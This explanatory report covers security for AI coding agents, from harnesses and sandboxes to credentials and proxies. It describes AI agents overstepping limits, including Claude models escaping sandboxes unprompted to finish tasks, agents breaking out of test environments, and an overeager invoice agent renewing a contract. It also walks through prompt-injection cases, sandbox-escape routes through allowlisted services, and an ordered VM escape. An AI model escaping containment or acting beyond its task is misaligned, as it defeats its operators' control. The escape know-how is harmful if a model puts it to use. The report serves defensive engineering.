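# Securing AI Agents from Inference to Hardware: Sandboxes, Harnesses, Identity, Keys and Hardware Trust

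## What layers lie between an agent's request and the hardware?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. A tool can be almost any software, such as a command line, a web search or a company's payment system. The model only produces text, which other programs turn into actions. Those actions run on ordinary computers, where they can reach files and passwords. Securing an agent therefore means securing every layer, from the servers that run the model down to the processor that executes its commands.

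Most of that stack is older than language models, and engineers know a good deal about defending it. The new component, at the top, chooses actions by reading text and may act on text an attacker wrote.

### One tool call, down and back

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, gives the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser, the part of a program that turns raw text into structured data. The agent may read the code in its private repository, run approved tests and open a draft pull request (a proposed change for others to review). It may not merge the change into the official code or deploy anything to production.

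```
Inference service        runs the model, returns text or a tool call
      |
Harness                  builds the prompt, checks the call, passes it on
      |
Execution environment    runs the command --> credential --> external service
      |                                                      (the code host)
Operating system         controls files, processes and network
      |
Firmware                 starts the machine, loads the operating system
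      |
Chip                     executes instructions, separates memory
```

When the agent needs to run the parser's tests, the work starts in the harness, the software that assembles the model's context, passes on its tool calls and decides which of them may run. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the harness combines standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working folder and the developer's request into one long prompt, then sends it to the inference service, the servers that run the model. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the service returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, a short structured record with the name of a tool and its arguments. For the parser tests, the call would contain a shell command and the folder to run it in, but at this point it is still text and has not affected any file.

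The harness checks the request against its rules, then runs it, blocks it or sends it to a person for approval. If the call goes ahead, the command starts in the execution environment, which may be the developer's laptop, a container on a server or a virtual machine. The command can open a file or reach the network only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks whether the process has permission. The kernel relies on the processor to keep each program's memory separate, and on the firmware, the low-level code that starts the machine, to have loaded the genuine kernel. Nobody re-examines these lower layers at each call, so they have to be right beforehand.

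The test results take a shorter path back to the model. The harness adds the tests' output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole conversation to the inference service again. This loop repeats until the model returns a message instead of a tool call. According to Bolin, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

Opening the draft pull request takes one more step because the repository is on an outside service that requires credentials. The simplest design leaves an access token, a string that works like a password, in the container where the agent runs its commands. Anthropic's hosted agents originally worked this way, with the harness, the session log and the agent's generated code all in one container. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an attacker could obtain the tokens just by getting the model to read its own environment, then use them to start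 new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic moved the harness out of the container and put the tokens for outside tools in a vault. A proxy now fetches the credential and makes the call, so neither the harness nor the generated code holds it. This kind of proxy is called a credential broker.

The code host then applies its own rules. Ideally it receives a delegated token, a short-lived credential that identifies the software, whom it acts for and the limits on what it may do. In this case, the token would allow a draft but not a merge.

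The diagram omits the machines that run the inference service and the code host, each with its own operating system, firmware and chips. The inference service usually runs in a model company's data centre. One pull request can depend on three such stacks with three different owners, and even a harness on a company's own laptop may send prompts, retrieved files and tool results to the model provider.

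### Why a harness is not a sandbox

A sandbox is an execution environment with restricted access to files, processes and network destinations. A product that asks permission before each command does not necessarily have a sandbox, because asking permission does not restrict what an approved command can reach. According to OpenAI's guide, a harness "does not inherently provide isolation or sandboxing"; those properties come from the environment and the controls around it.

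The Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself supplies. Users can add other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software, but those tools run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

The two also fail separately. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) points out that a properly isolated process can still carry out an unauthorised, destructive operation inside its own workspace. For example, the parser agent could delete every test in the project folder if the permission rules let it, even with the sandbox intact. Conversely, no approval rule can contain a process that has already broken out of its sandbox.

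Definitions of "harness" vary in what they include. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, and *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) both define it as everything except the model. Gertler and colleagues count sandboxing as one of eight harness components, though they list permissions separately. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets four conditions: a loop, a tool interface, active management of the context, and at least one control that works whether or not the model complies. A sandbox could be that control, but so could other mechanisms. *SafeHarness* (2026) places the execution environment outside the harness.

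Red Hat uses "harness" even more narrowly. It calls the program that drives the loop the "runtime", and reserves "harness" for the layer of instructions, tools and tests that helps the agent do good work. The argument for the split is that a sandbox takes capabilities away while a harness adds them.

Some of this is only vocabulary, but a buyer can't tell from the phrase "secure harness" whether anything confines the process. If the harness is defined as separate from the execution environment, the buyer at least has to ask about confinement.

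### How an agent differs from an ordinary cloud service

Agents run on much the same infrastructure as other cloud software, including containers, credentials and networked services. But Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) argue in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that the usual security model fits agents badly, chiefly because data can steer the program. In an ordinary service, the code determines what happens, so the service processes an invoice with "delete the customer database" in its notes field like any other. An agent's model chooses the next action based on everything in its context, so a document can redirect the agent's work without bypassing any password check.

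Forough and colleagues add three differences. An agent's actual instructions are in natural language, so software cannot check them the way it checks a request with defined data types. Agents also accumulate sensitive material over long periods. And when one agent hands work to another, there is no standard way to prove that the final action stayed within what the user originally allowed.

Attackers exploit the first difference through prompt injection. The term dates from 2022 and covers cases where a developer combines trusted instructions with untrusted content in one prompt and relies on the model to keep them apart. The attack is indirect when an attacker without direct access plants text in something the system will later read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of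 a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application. SQL injection is an older attack in which a database runs input typed into a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent it by passing the input in a form the database will never execute. A language model has no such form because it predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem.

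*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the model's final reply also hid what had happened. Contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so real attackers would usually do worse. But successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate over repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, a 0.5% rate would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 tries.

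Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's own figures from a test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that attackers failed against Opus 5 in all 129 browser scenarios. An attacker who can plant text in thousands of repositories would still find a 2.0% success rate worth exploiting.

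### Four sources of harm

The first source is hostile text. In OpenAI's example, the repository contains text instructing the parser agent to install an unapproved dependency (a package of outside code) and switch off a security test. Marc David's *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026) describes a similar real case from October 2026, in which the company Forever Security found a planted instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file contained instructions for a coding agent to install a known malicious package. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran, and it never learned how the file got there.

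An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker. An engineering post by Anthropic lists "overeager behavior" first among four reasons for dangerous actions, in which the agent understands the goal but goes too far in pursuing it. OpenAI's guide gives the hypothetical example of an invoice agent that notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices keep flowing. The vendor and the amount might be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to sign a contract.

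An agent also depends on models, plugins and packages from outside suppliers, and an attacker who alters one of them can compromise the agent without having to manipulate the model through its input. In September 2026, AIR Security disclosed a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that plugin marketplaces tie each plugin to one reviewed version of its code. The four agents requested that version but never checked that the files they received matched it.

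The last source is a privileged insider, such as an administrator who can rewrite the rules, or the infrastructure operator, such as a cloud company whose staff control the machine. Whoever controls the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can read unprotected memory inside them, including prompts and credentials. Rules in the harness can't prevent this because the hypervisor runs beneath the harness.

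| Layer | Hostile text | Agent exceeds its task | Compromised supplier | Insider or operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Lowers the odds | Lowers the odds | No help if the model itself is bad | No help |
| Harness rules and approvals | Stop the actions they cover | Stop the actions they cover | Fail if the harness is the bad part | No help against whoever controls the harness |
| Sandbox and network limits | Cap the reach, allow misuse inside it | Same | Contain bad code that runs inside | No help against whoever controls the host |
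| Scoped credentials and the external service's own rules | Stop forbidden actions such as a merge | Same | Limit what a stolen token can do | Limit a stolen token, not the service's own administrators |
| Integrity proofs on files and logs | No help: the text can be genuine | Record it, do not stop it | Catch changes after signing, not before | Expose tampering if someone else does the checking |
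| Hardware isolation with attestation (a signed report of what a machine runs) | No help | No help | Identifies the software, cannot vouch for it | Protects data in use, not availability |

Hardware isolation, in the bottom row, is the only layer built to keep the machine's operator out, but it does not protect against planted instructions. Forough and colleagues stress that protected hardware will faithfully execute a misdirected plan. The code host's refusal to merge, by contrast, holds whether an attacker misled the parser agent or the agent overstepped its task on its own, and the host does not need to determine which happened.

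### Limiting what can go wrong

Least privilege is the old rule that each program should have only the access its task requires. Agents tend to break it because the quickest way to set one up is to let it use its owner's account. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how hidden text in Microsoft's code-hosting service can lead a coding agent to sensitive data through the developer's own permissions, which the agent had from the start. David C relays a stricter version of the rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is sound, but applying it literally can keep an agent from doing its job. The parser agent, for example, would lose access to the private code as soon as it read a stranger's bug report.

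The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, so it differs from claim to claim. "The agent cannot merge" depends on the code host's permission check, the service that issued the token, and there being no stronger token within the agent's reach. It does not depend on the model. "The source code never leaves the sandbox" adds the kernel, the network filter, the firmware and the chip to the base. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) keeps the model out of the base on principle and treats it as an operating system treats a user who might fall for a phishing email. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent platform, includes language-model classifiers in the base, so its security depends on filters that an attacker may be able to manipulate. The paper acknowledges that the base is large and that nobody has yet measured how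 well the classifiers resist attack in this role.

Blast radius is the harm still possible after all enforced controls have acted. OpenAI's guide distinguishes it from the reachable surface, which is all the data, systems and destinations the agent can get to, and from the worst effect the agent can complete before someone else has to decide. When the parser agent's controls work, the remaining harm to the code is modest: wasted time, or a bad draft that a careless reviewer approves. Secrecy is harder to protect because the agent has to read private source code to do its work, and blocking merges doesn't stop that code from leaving through a connection the agent is allowed to use.

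## How does a sandbox confine an agent, and how far can it be trusted?

Sandboxes are much older than AI agents. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020), a set of university course notes, describes traditional uses such as running a game from an unknown developer without putting the whole system at risk. A game needs little from the rest of the machine, but the parser agent needs private source code, a compiler, a way to fetch packages and a route to the code host, and its sandbox has to leave an opening for each. Many of the published failures have come through such openings while the isolation itself held.

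### Following one request through the wall

Suppose the agent runs the parser's tests, and one of them tries to open a file of cloud passwords in the developer's home folder. The test does this with a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kinds of sandbox differ mainly in which kernel handles that request.

```
Operating-system rules   program --> host kernel, with extra checks
Container                program --> host kernel, with a private view of the machine
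gVisor                   program --> gVisor's own kernel --> host kernel (few calls)
MicroVM or full VM       program --> guest kernel --> virtual device --> hypervisor
```

The lightest sandboxes add rules to the machine's existing kernel. On Linux, seccomp checks each system call and can refuse whole types of call. It can check only the call's number and raw arguments. For a file, the argument is a memory address rather than a name, so seccomp can't tell the password file from the parser's source code. Landlock can, because its rules apply to files and folders. A program uses Landlock to give up access to everything outside a chosen list, and any program it starts inherits the limit. Bubblewrap builds a separate view of the file system that contains only selected folders, so when the test tries to open the password file, the kernel reports that the file does not exist. On macOS, Seatbelt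 checks each request against a profile of permitted actions.

With all four tools, the host kernel still processes the call. Linux has several hundred system calls, and a bug in any that the rules allow could give the test control of the kernel. Because the kernel enforces the rules, the test could then bypass them, and the attacker could read every file on the laptop.

A container gives the programs inside it a private view of files, processes and network, and limits their memory and processor time. It usually carries its own installed software, so from inside it looks like a separate computer. The test's call fails because nobody put the password file in the container. But all the containers on a server share one kernel, so a kernel bug can expose the server and every other customer on it. E2B, a company that sells sandboxes, describes a Linux flaw that let one container affect all the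 others on its host. The software that sets up containers can also have flaws. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, confirms one, since patched, in the program that starts containers for many agent sandboxes.

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel in between. This kernel is an ordinary program that carries out Linux's system calls itself. It intercepts the test's request, looks in the folders available to the sandbox and finds no password file. For its own work it makes only a small set of calls to the host kernel, which puts most of Linux's code, and the bugs in it, out of the test's reach. An attacker who finds a bug in gVisor takes over a process with few rights, and still needs a host kernel flaw that those few calls can trigger. The longer route makes system calls slower, and some programs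 fail because gVisor does not support everything that Linux does.

A virtual machine gives the agent a complete guest kernel. The test's call to open a file goes to that kernel, which returns an error if the file is not on the virtual disk. The host takes part only when the guest needs hardware. For example, to read a block from its disk, the guest kernel leaves a request with a virtual device. The processor then pauses the guest and hands control to the hypervisor, which fetches the block. An attacker who exploits a bug in the guest kernel gains control of only the guest. To escape, the attacker needs another bug, in the hypervisor or a virtual device, and a hypervisor bug can expose every virtual machine on the host.

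Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud, is a microVM, a virtual machine with only a handful of virtual devices, which leaves little code to attack. A full virtual machine adds the equipment of a normal computer, such as a display, sound, USB ports and shared folders. Each extra device adds host software that handles data the guest controls. Both kinds protect the host from the agent, but protecting the agent from whoever runs the host requires special processor features.

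### What isolation costs

Anthropic uses three of these designs. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, code from the claude.ai chat service runs in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, its coding agent, can use Seatbelt or Bubblewrap on the developer's own machine. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a full virtual machine on the user's desktop. Anthropic gives no figures for start-up times, but describes low latency for the operating-system sandbox, a container start for claude.ai, and a full boot for Cowork. A microVM usually starts in a fraction of a second. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can start a sandbox once and keep it for the whole session.

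Agents also need a way to undo damage they cause. DeltaBox, one of the systems in Rashidi's survey, saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint, so saving and restoring each take less than ten milliseconds. Another design groups the agent's actions into reversible units, and in its developers' own tests it restored the earlier state every time. Rollback only covers changes inside the sandbox, so it can't withdraw an email the agent has sent. A guide to execution isolation from AI Engineer therefore treats snapshots and recovering from effects outside the sandbox as separate problems.

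Isolation can also make a product less reliable. Anthropic first ran Cowork's whole agent loop inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all. Anthropic then moved the loop outside and kept only code execution inside, so Claude can still respond and help the user find the fault if the machine fails. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes often about sandboxes, has released tools that apply the same pattern to Claude Code, Codex and Pi.

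Corporate security teams raised another problem with Cowork. Their software monitors the programs on each employee's computer, but the virtual machine that confines the agent also hides its activity, so the software detects only a single opaque process. Administrators can collect Cowork's logs afterwards, which Anthropic concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

Despite these drawbacks, a sandbox saves people time. When Anthropic added one to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84% because the agent no longer had to ask before acting within the sandbox.

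### Limits on files and network traffic

Someone has to decide which of the host's folders appear inside the sandbox. Cowork offers three settings for each folder: read-only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. The parser agent has to edit code, so it can't use the read-only setting, but the no-delete setting would stop it from removing the tests. Credentials don't need to be in the sandbox, and Cowork leaves them in the host's password store.

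Each host folder shared with a sandbox weakens the sandbox's isolation. Hermes, a coding agent from Nous Research, accounts for this. *Harness Engineering* found that Hermes skips its checks for dangerous commands when it runs in a container, which would confine the damage, but restores them if the user connects a host folder.

The safest starting point for the network is default-deny egress, which blocks every outbound connection unless a rule permits it. An allowlist specifies the permitted destinations, and a proxy, a program that relays traffic, checks each request against the list. The parser agent's list might include only the code host and one package registry.

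The check does little if programs can bypass the proxy. Many programs use a proxy only when a setting specifies one, and the developer who blogs as gouthamve found that a messaging library ignored the setting. A stricter design leaves programs no way around the check. Codex on Linux can start commands with no network connection of their own, and gVisor has its own networking code, where an operator can intercept every request. Vercel, a cloud company, puts its firewall outside the virtual machine, where the code inside can't reach it. Compare the Cloud's *Vercel Stakes $1 Million on Nobody Breaking Its AI Sandbox* reports that the firewall also covers the lookups that turn a website's name into an address.

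Such limits matter even when the model is well trained. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that would make it send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, Anthropic's safeguards in the model had nothing suspicious to detect. Blocking the network connection or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have prevented the transfer whatever the model did.

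One weakness of an allowlist is that approving a destination also approves everything the destination can do. An outside researcher showed that data could leave Cowork for an attacker's account through Anthropic's own programming interface, which was on the allowlist. Anthropic now describes each entry as a "capability grant" covering every function the service offers. It also added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token. This closes the gap by checking whose account a request uses, but the proxy runs inside the virtual machine and so depends on the guest kernel.

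An approved server can also pass data on to someone else. In October 2026 AIR Security reported that an agent could use an approved server to send data from Vercel Sandbox to a destination that was not on the approved list. All the traffic leaving the sandbox had gone to a permitted address. According to *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026), AIR had found no sign of real attacks, and Vercel had told AIR that it needed time to work out a patch.

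For the claim that "the source code never leaves the sandbox", the trusted computing base includes every service on the allowlist, plus whatever those services will contact on request. It helps to shorten the list and to restrict what each request may do. Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, gives the example of a refund agent whose requests pass through a gateway that allows only refunds below 500. The gateway sits outside the agent, so nothing in the agent's prompt or memory can change the rule.

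CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes a gym reservation agent whose permissions limited which service it could call but not whose reservations it could change. A sandbox could not have fixed this, because the agent had a legitimate reason to reach the service.

### Programs that trust the agent's files

A coding agent must be able to write to the project folder, which contains tests and build scripts that are meant to run, and settings that other programs load automatically. If the developer uses an ordinary terminal to run tests that the agent edited, the agent's code runs on the laptop outside the sandbox, with all the developer's rights.

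Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) report in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that their company, Pillar Security, got past the sandboxes or command restrictions of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In almost every case, they say, this worked because a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on something the agent had written. They conclude that an agent's blast radius includes everything it can write that the host will later trust.

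Pillar lists five of its seven findings as fixed. Google accepted the other two, both in Antigravity, as valid but lowered their severity, saying they would be difficult to exploit partly because the user would first have to trust a malicious repository or be deceived in some other way. That is an obstacle, but not a high one for developers. Anthropic observes that they already install packages from untrusted sources several times a week.

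Background services on the same machine raise a similar problem. A developer's laptop, for example, may run a service that manages containers and has broad control over the host. If a sandboxed agent can send requests to this service, it can use the service to do things the sandbox forbids it to do directly. Those actions are then limited only by the service's own checks on requests, and it may not have any.

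Cohen and colleagues recommend blocking access to such services unless a task needs them. They also suggest that the product ask for approval when an agent creates a file that makes another program run, apply the agent's restrictions to helper programs, and track which files the agent wrote and which came from the user or the repository.

They also advise denying everything by default and then adding permissions, because a list of forbidden actions always misses something. Rashidi's survey cites a study from a related area, ShellSieve, which tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found between 69.0% and 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

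A careful team could let the parser agent's work leave the sandbox only as a draft pull request, then run the changed tests in a second sandbox that holds no secrets. That would keep the agent's code off the developer's laptop until someone had reviewed it.

### Which coding agents have a sandbox?

*Harness Engineering* compared the source code of eleven agents as of July 2026, except for Claude Code, whose newest available source dated from March.

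| What the agent provides | Agents |
|---|---|
| Its own sandbox for Linux, macOS and Windows | Codex, Gemini CLI |
| Execution in containers or other separate environments | OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes |
| An optional operating-system sandbox | Claude Code |
| An optional separate copy of the project, with no operating-system sandbox | Mistral Vibe |
| No sandbox | Aider, OpenCode, Pi, OpenClaw |

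Codex has one of the most thorough sandbox designs. On Linux it uses Bubblewrap to make the file system read-only except for chosen folders, and falls back to Landlock on older set-ups. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, and on Windows it runs commands under an account token with reduced rights.

The size of an agent's codebase does not explain whether it has a sandbox. Codex, Gemini CLI and Hermes are all very large programs, but Hermes has no operating-system isolation of its own. It can run commands in any of six execution environments, and the user's protection depends on which one they choose. A native sandbox takes thousands of lines of code, and some teams have put that effort into permission rules instead.

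Pi's developers deliberately left out a sandbox, arguing in the documentation that a partial one inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". That concern is reasonable. Users can add isolation through extensions, but without it the agent runs with all of their permissions. The word "sandbox" can also mislead. In OpenCode's source code, it refers to a separate working copy of the project, which keeps the agent's edits apart from the user's but does not confine a process.

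The table may understate the sandboxing available in OpenClaw, a personal assistant that passes coding work to other agents. Sophos, a security company, reports that OpenClaw can run tool calls in a separate container for each session if the user turns this on. OpenClaw's documentation describes the container as "not a perfect security boundary".

A sandbox doesn't guarantee security either. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in 2026, contestants demonstrated security flaws in all three coding agents on the target list: Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that manipulated the model's output without crossing a security boundary.

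### Is a virtual machine enough?

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) reports on a test for the security firm Trail of Bits in which OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber, instructed to break out of a standard virtual machine on Dinaburg's Linux computer, did so three times. Until recently, most engineers would have recommended a virtual machine for an agent they did not trust. Dinaburg now advises treating cyber-capable agents as an "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a patient, well-resourced attacker.

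Some of the conditions favoured the model. Dinaburg started the agent on the host and let it log in to the virtual machine, so it could learn about the host more easily than an agent confined from the start. The host ran an older version of Debian that lacked some fixes, and certain processor protections were switched off. The attempt he counts as the first escape crashed the computer before the escape was complete, and he had to restart it by hand. In a well-run data centre, a crash like that should set off an alarm.

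Installing patches promptly would not have prevented the last escape. By then Dinaburg had rebuilt the virtual machine software from its latest source code with only the features he needed, and the model escaped mostly through flaws that nobody had reported. The agent also worked for about twelve hours with little guidance, a persistence that defenders used to expect only from skilled people.

Dinaburg's result applies most directly to general-purpose virtual machines. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him on an "off-the-shelf VM" that exposes too much software, where even running a display adds risk. He did not test Firecracker, which has no display and few other devices. But Firecracker relies on the same part of the Linux kernel as his virtual machine, so it would share some flaws.

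Across Anthropic's products, the hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable, while the network proxy that Anthropic wrote itself failed. Anthropic attributes the difference to the years that skilled attackers spent testing the standard components before agents existed. This doesn't necessarily contradict Dinaburg's experience, because most agents in Anthropic's products do ordinary work, whereas Dinaburg's were ordered to escape. A good record under ordinary use is little evidence of how well the same components would withstand a determined attack by a model trained in hacking. Anthropic has also seen Claude models escape a sandbox without such orders, just to finish a task.

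Companies that sell isolation respond by strengthening the barriers and adding more of them. E2B gives each sandbox its own Firecracker virtual machine, with a minimal kernel that leaves out components agents don't need. This design means an attacker who exploited a bug in the guest kernel would still have to break out of Firecracker. But Dinaburg's test shows that a capable model can sometimes manage that further step, at least on a more exposed system.

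Vercel runs a container inside a Firecracker virtual machine. It argues that the virtual machine is only half of the protection, because an agent needs only one overlooked network path to get out. In August 2026 it invited hackers to attack both halves. According to The Stack, the contest ran for two weeks and offered a share of $1 million, with up to $50,000 for each flaw. AIR's finding two months later concerned the network half, so it supports Vercel's argument but reflects badly on its product. Such a contest can find flaws, but two weeks without a winner would not show that none exist.

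Red Hat (2026) recommends two sandboxes: a microVM and, inside it, a sandbox that enforces rules on the agent's actions. Using both makes sense because a microVM will not stop an agent from sending secrets over a permitted connection, and a rule-based sandbox on a shared kernel is exposed to kernel bugs.

Other experts blame poor engineering. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek said that an open-weight model from 2025 could do the same in most networks, given the right harness. In the same comment, which Willison quotes, he added that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had sounder sandboxes. He may well be right about that case, but his argument does not cover Dinaburg's last escape, where the software was up to date.

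In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, weighs these positions. He offers considerable support for the view that operators were careless: OpenAI's staff saw a warning sign weeks before they acted, and they left a known flaw unpatched. But he also raises a problem that a stronger sandbox would not solve. Agents in separate sandboxes found that they could leave instructions for one another in a shared package cache, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. Green compares this to a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself between machines. Personal agents that read the same email, chat messages and documents could spread instructions in a similar way. He notes that OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will spread self-copying instructions, though no such worm has yet appeared outside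 tests.

In Green's example, the agents could act together through a shared cache even if every sandbox worked as designed and no agent touched another's files or memory. To contain the group, an operator would also have to give each agent its own cache or make the shared one read-only for all of them.

According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers at METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, believe better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents grow more capable. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, observe that the AI safety community has largely treated the incidents as a failure of alignment, meaning that the models did not behave as their developers intended. They look for a middle ground between that view and the one common in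 cybersecurity.

People disagree partly because they have different agents in mind. For an ordinary coding agent that might follow a planted instruction, an operating-system sandbox or a container with few secrets inside and almost no network access removes much of the danger, with few drawbacks. For a model with strong hacking skills, Dinaburg's evidence is enough to reject a standard virtual machine as the only barrier. Such a model should run on a separate machine that holds nothing valuable and can reach very few network destinations, while someone watches for crashes and odd traffic.

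There is less evidence for choosing between gVisor, Firecracker and other sandboxes. Rashidi found that researchers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never compare them on the same benchmark. The closest work to such a comparison in the survey is SandboxEscapeBench, which plants known weaknesses in containers and shows that leading models can find and exploit them. That is good evidence against badly configured containers, but it doesn't show whether gVisor or Firecracker would resist attack longer. For now, buyers have to rely on the designs and the vendors' own accounts.

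## Which rules does the harness enforce, and what do they cost?

Within the limits of the sandbox, the harness applies its own rules to the model's requests. Developers see these rules mostly as settings, such as asking before running a command, never deleting files, or not trusting a particular folder. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed these settings in 40 coding harnesses, then switched them on and off in six to measure how many attacks they stopped and how much useful work they prevented.

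### Where the rules sit in the loop

Zhu and colleagues divide the loop into five stages: assemble the context, plan an action, authorise it, execute it and update the context with the result. The ten mechanisms they identified fit these stages roughly as follows.

| Stage | Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble | Project trust | Loads a repository's own settings, instructions and programs only if the user trusts the project |
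| Assemble, update | Prompt-injection filter | Flags or removes suspicious instructions in files, web pages and tool results |
| Authorise | Command allowlist | Runs listed commands, and refuses the rest or asks about them |
| Authorise | Command denylist | Refuses listed commands |
| Authorise | Tool permissions | Limit which MCP servers and tools the agent can use |
| Authorise | Auto-approve | Skips some or all requests for confirmation |
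| Authorise, execute | Path restriction | Limits which files the agent can read or change |
| Authorise, execute | Read-only mode | Prevents lasting changes |
| Authorise, execute | Network isolation | Blocks all network destinations or all but a chosen few |
| Update | Audit log | Records actions and decisions for later review |

Unlike the others, auto-approve removes a protection. No mechanism acts on the planning stage, where only the model's training and the text in its context influence the plan. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) points out that records of an agent's work can later become part of its stored memory, so an instruction planted in that text could return in another session.

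### Enforced rules and advice

A system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, might tell the parser agent to stay inside the project folder, but this is advice that works only if the model follows it. Ordinary code enforces a path restriction by checking each request against a list, so the result is the same whatever the model has read.

Advice can have a large effect. Rashidi cites a benchmark of 500 scenarios that measured how often agents took actions nobody had asked for. When the researchers removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do, the rate for Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. A sentence planted by an attacker might change an agent's behaviour as much.

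Some products enforce a setting that others treat only as advice. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes software that translates one list of permitted tools into each coding agent's format. Claude Code enforces the list from the start of the session, but Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro do not enforce it while the agent runs.

Some products use a second model to review risky actions. The harness enforces the verdict, but the verdict is still a model's judgement, and hostile text might sway it.

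*AgentKernel* notes that many harness rules inspect the parameters of a tool call but don't control what the resulting process does. If the parser agent asks to run the tests, the command's parameters look harmless, but a test might start another program that deletes files.

### How common are these protections?

Three language models and two researchers separately judged, for each of the 400 pairs of harness and mechanism, whether the harness had the mechanism and whether it was on by default. They confirmed the mechanism as present in 205 pairs and absent in 83, and could not settle the other 112. They could not settle 53% of the pairs for closed-source products, compared with 16% for open-source ones. A careful buyer would also be unable to find out which of these mechanisms many commercial agents have.

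Of the 205 confirmed mechanisms, 109 are opt-in, meaning they stay off until the user turns them on. That count slightly overstates the problem because it includes 26 cases of auto-approve, which is safer off. Without auto-approve, 83 of 175 protections are opt-in, still nearly half. Tool permissions and audit logs are usually on by default, while read-only mode is almost always off. Only four products have a confirmed prompt-injection filter.

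### What happened when researchers switched them on

The experiment used 23 coding tasks and nine of the ten mechanisms, leaving out audit logs because they don't block anything. The user's request was always legitimate, but the researchers planted misleading material where the agent would find it. In one task, the maintenance notes for a job scheduler described deleting the whole queue as a normal part of the repair.

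Zhu and colleagues ran each combination of task, harness and setting ten times in a fresh container, for 2,500 trials in all. Every harness used the same model, GLM-5.2. Programs then checked files, databases and network records for signs that the agent had done the requested work or met the attacker's goals. The percentages below are shares of those checks, so 80% useful work does not mean the agent finished 80% of the tasks.

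| Mechanism | Harnesses compared | Attack success, off → on | Useful work, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve | 6 | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Command allowlist | 6 | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 4 | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Tool permissions | 6 | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
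| Path restriction | 4 | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Project trust | 5 | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Prompt-injection filter | 1 | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

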